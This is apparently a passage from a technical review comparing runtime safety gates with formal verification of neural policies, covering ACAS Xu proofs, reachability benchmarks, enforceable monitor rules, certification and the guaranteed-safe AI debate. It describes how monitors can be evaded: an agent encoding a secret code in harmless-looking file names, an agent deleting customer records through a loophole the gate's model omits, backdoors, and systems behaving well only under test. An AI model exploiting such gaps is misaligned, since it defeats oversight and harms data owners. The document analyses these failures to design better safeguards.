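- The policy can cause harm only through actions that the gate examines before they take effect.
- The check is sound, so it accepts an action only if the action is safe in the world model.
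- The world model covers everything the real plant and its surroundings can do.
- A fallback is always available.
- The gate accepts the action or switches to the fallback before the deadline.

If all five are true, the plant starts in the recoverable set and no action that reaches the actuators can move it out of that set, whatever the policy proposes.

The argument for gating actions instead of verifying the policy is strongest when the policy changes after deployment. A manufacturer that updates its driving network every week would need a new proof about the network each time, but the gate's proof stays valid as long as the car and its surroundings still fit the model. The argument is also strong when the policy may hide dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could build a backdoor into a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing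 its trigger, and that a system might behave well only because it recognises a test. A sound gate blocks the dangerous action in both cases, and engineers don't have to find out why the policy proposed it.

### What a proof about the policy has to show

Let $\pi(x)$ be the action that the policy chooses in state $x$. To show that the policy is safe without a gate, engineers can prove that

$$f(x,\pi(x),d) \in R \quad\text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every } d \in D,$$

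where $R$ is now any set of states that contains no accidents. A gate tests almost the same condition, but only for the state the plant is in and the action the policy has just proposed. The offline proof has to cover every state in $R$, including many that the plant will never visit. In return, nothing has to run online and nothing interrupts the policy.

Many proofs about neural networks establish much less than this. The best-known examples concern the networks that replaced the ACAS Xu table, a set of 45 that takes up about 3 MB according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). One property studied requires the network to command a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property by turning too late, or by reversing the turn a few seconds afterwards, and the aircraft may still collide. *Guaranteeing Safety for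 Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include the aircraft's motion.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks keep aircraft apart. They made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so the networks behaved like a finite table. Starting from every possible collision, their program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those states would have produced the required advisory. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or it reached a state outside the system's range of about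 60,000 ft, where an encounter begins.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe for aircraft that fly at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they again found a collision with the original networks. They checked for collisions only once a second, so the proof could miss a collision between checks. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft collision zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

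Random tests were a poor substitute for verification. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions, or one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07, so most test campaigns of that size would have produced no collisions.

An input–output property can guarantee separation if engineers derive it from the aircraft's motion. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes such a property, called *safeability*, which forbids any advisory that would lead to a state with no safe advisory left. This is the recoverable-set condition. The paper in effect puts the gate inside the policy by building this condition into the network, so that a forbidden advisory can never receive the highest score.

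### How far closed-loop proofs reach

To prove a neural controller safe in closed loop, tools can apply reachability analysis to the plant and the network together, as Li and colleagues explain. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their new tool with five others on 12 problems from a yearly competition. In four of the problems, the specification turned out to be false. The results for the other eight were:

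| Problem | State variables | Control steps | New tool | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, second version | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7.4 s |
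| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

The docking problem has only four variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Part of the difficulty is that the calculated sets grow. The new tool encloses the reachable states in a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, and if the true set rotates, each new box has to be larger than the set. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why an existing tool that uses more flexible shapes was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems.

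The networks in these problems are small, and the proofs cover short periods. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons and a unicycle controller with one layer of 500. The cruise-control proof covers only the first five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down, for starting speeds within a range of 0.2 m/s. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 competition again had 12 problems.

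*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for such proofs at hundreds of neurons and describes direct verification of planners with millions as intractable. As a compromise, it proposes that the large network plan a path and a small, verified controller make the vehicle follow it. Bak and Tran's rounding method works for a network of any size because it only has to run the network, but the number of possible inputs must be small. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has too many, at $2^{10{,}000}$.

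A gate's proof avoids these limits because it concerns only the plant and the fallback. For instance, the ellipsoid method for linear feedback has produced a safety filter for a twelve-variable quadrotor. For a large policy, the practical choice is therefore between a gate and no proof. Whether a gate can replace verification then depends on whether the premises of its proof are true.

### Harm that no single run reveals

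A gate watches one run of the system. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Such a rule must satisfy three conditions:

- Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, regardless of what other runs would have looked like.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
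- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

"The car never hits an obstacle" satisfies all three, but "the agent never reveals a secret" fails the first. Suppose an agent reads a six-digit code and then saves a report under a name it chooses. It could use a scheme that assigns a different harmless file name to each of the million possible codes. Anyone who knows the scheme can read the code from the file name, but the gate observes only a permitted name. Whether the name reveals anything depends on which name the agent would have chosen for a different code.

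A gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has read a confidential file, but this also blocks harmless ones. Another proposal is to accept an answer only with a proof that no other answer is correct. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This may work for some mathematical problems, but a report can have many acceptable wordings.

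The rule "Every user eventually gets access" fails the third condition, because access might always come later. Adding a time limit, such as ten seconds, makes every violation detectable, but Schneider's monitor still can't enforce the rule because stopping a program doesn't stop time. A gate on a moving machine has the same problem, so it needs a prepared fallback. Monitors that can insert their own actions can enforce some rules that Schneider's can't.

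Even an enforceable rule protects only against actions that reach the gate. Schneider notes that a ban on sending messages works only if designers have identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. The list of possible ways to act is short for a car, because its policy can act only through the steering, brakes and motor, but a software agent's list grows with every new tool.

### When the policy finds the gate's mistakes

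Let $E$ be the set of state-action pairs for which the gate accepts the action even though the real plant could then leave the recoverable set. If $E$ is empty, the choice of policy doesn't affect safety. Otherwise, the risk depends on how often the policy produces a pair in $E$.

In the wet-road example, the brakes are weaker than the gate assumes, so the gate intervenes too late. A cautious policy brakes much earlier, so the gate would appear reliable in tests with that policy. But a policy trained to minimise travel time learns to brake as late as the gate allows, and hits the obstacle.

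A policy can also learn to exploit an omission in the world model. Suppose an agent is rewarded for freeing disk space, and a gate forbids it to delete customer records. If the world model leaves out a nightly program that empties the temporary folder, the gate will allow the agent to move records there, and the program will delete them. Once the agent has tried this, training will favour it because it frees space and the gate doesn't block it, even if the agent has no intention to deceive anyone.

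Training with the gate and training without it also both have drawbacks. With the gate on, accidents are rare during training, but the policy may never learn to avoid them. If the gate replaces every proposal with full braking, the car's behaviour and the reward are the same whatever the policy proposes. Training then does not teach the policy to brake, and it will drive on if the gate ever fails. Engineers can penalise each intervention, but this also rewards dangerous proposals that the gate misses. A policy trained without the gate can learn from simulated crashes, but in operation the gate will put it in situations it has not met before.

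Learned world models may make such errors more common. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that these models predict well but usually don't represent the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal links that a safety argument needs. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how the risk changes when visibility or the car's own sensors get worse. A gate needs a bound on everything that could happen next, which a prediction of the most likely outcome doesn't provide.

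### Safety without progress

A gate's proof shows that the system stays safe, but not that the policy reaches its goal. A proof about the policy can show both. Several of the competition problems require the plant to avoid danger and also reach a target region by a deadline, which is 10 seconds for the unicycle.

In the experiments with gates, the shield helped the Snake player win, because a collision loses the game, but stopping the household agent left more of its tasks unfinished.

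If the gate intervenes often, the fallback effectively becomes the main controller, and most of the benefit of the learned policy disappears. Engineers therefore have to measure how the policy performs together with its gate.

### What a gate can replace in certification

In commercial aviation, developers must show that the most serious failures are "extremely improbable", which means about one failure per billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues say that a gate removes the need to design the main controller to traditional safety standards, which may not fit a neural network, and they see this as a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers. The gate and the fallback have to meet the standards instead. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a practice for this arrangement, F3269, on using run time assurance to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions.

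But Hobbs and colleagues say that a gate should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not substitute for that confidence. To see how the two can work together, suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action $q$ times per flight hour, and the gate wrongly accepts a fraction $m$ of those actions. Accidents then happen at most $qm$ times per flight hour. If $m$ is one in 100,000, the policy may propose a dangerous action once in 10,000 flight hours and the system still meets the limit of one accident in a billion flight hours.

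This makes testing feasible. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that accidents happen at most once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without an accident. To show that the policy proposes a dangerous action at most once in 10,000 hours, they need about 30,000 hours without such a proposal, and they could simulate many of those hours if the simulation is accurate enough.

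The value of $m$ depends on the policy, and training against the gate can push $m$ towards 1. If it reached 1, the system in the example would have an accident every 10,000 hours. An update to the policy can change both numbers, so engineers have to repeat the tests even though the gate's proof is still valid.

Even with a proof about the policy, engineers still need evidence about the whole system. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the system that uses it. They recommend putting explicit boundaries around large pretrained models and concentrating formal proofs on the parts that engineers can specify and check.

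### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the replacement argument to AI in general. Their definition of a guaranteed-safe system requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, overestimating what could happen if feasible. They compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade.

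Critics accept that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains such as bridges. They object that its advocates use these domains to show that it is feasible, but use the dangers of much more general AI to show that it is needed. An AI system that talks to people could harm them through manipulation. To rule this out, the world model would have to bound the effect of any text on any reader. Critics doubt that any such bound could be both correct and useful, because a correct one might have to be so loose that almost every sentence would count as potentially harmful.

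Defenders reply that a model has to be correct but need not be precise. Knowing that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, for example, is enough to show that a machine won't overheat. The specification only has to exclude certain states, not capture everything people value. Defenders also expect AI systems to help build the models and write the proofs, which would make much larger models feasible.

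The reply is convincing for physical limits such as temperature, but less so for human behaviour, where there is no agreed list of states to exclude. Imprecise models can also keep the learned policy from acting, as Musau and colleagues found when uncertainty about their model car left the neural network with almost no time in control.

Defenders cite a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three additional springs, and the robot could beat most human players. The example supports the claim that simple models can predict well enough to be useful, but a safety guarantee would need a proven error bound, which this approximation lacks.

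Defenders of gating also suggest proving safety only for short periods and relying on a backup controller to keep the system recoverable. The difficulty then is defining a recoverable state. This is harder for a system that sends messages than for a car, because a backup controller can stop a car but can't make someone forget a message they have already read.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is, as ModelPlex does for physical plants. Another objection, that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need monitoring for errors in its world model, is therefore weaker. However, the monitor may still detect an error too late.

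Defenders now describe the approach as one of several safety methods and do not claim that it addresses every risk from AI. Critics have asked for an estimate of how much valuable work falls in domains that people can model well enough, and for a working demonstration.

A proof that a policy is safe needs the same world model and specification as a gate, so verifying the policy would not settle the dispute. Where nobody can supply them, developers have to rely on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the limits of testing with ChatGPT, whose developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.
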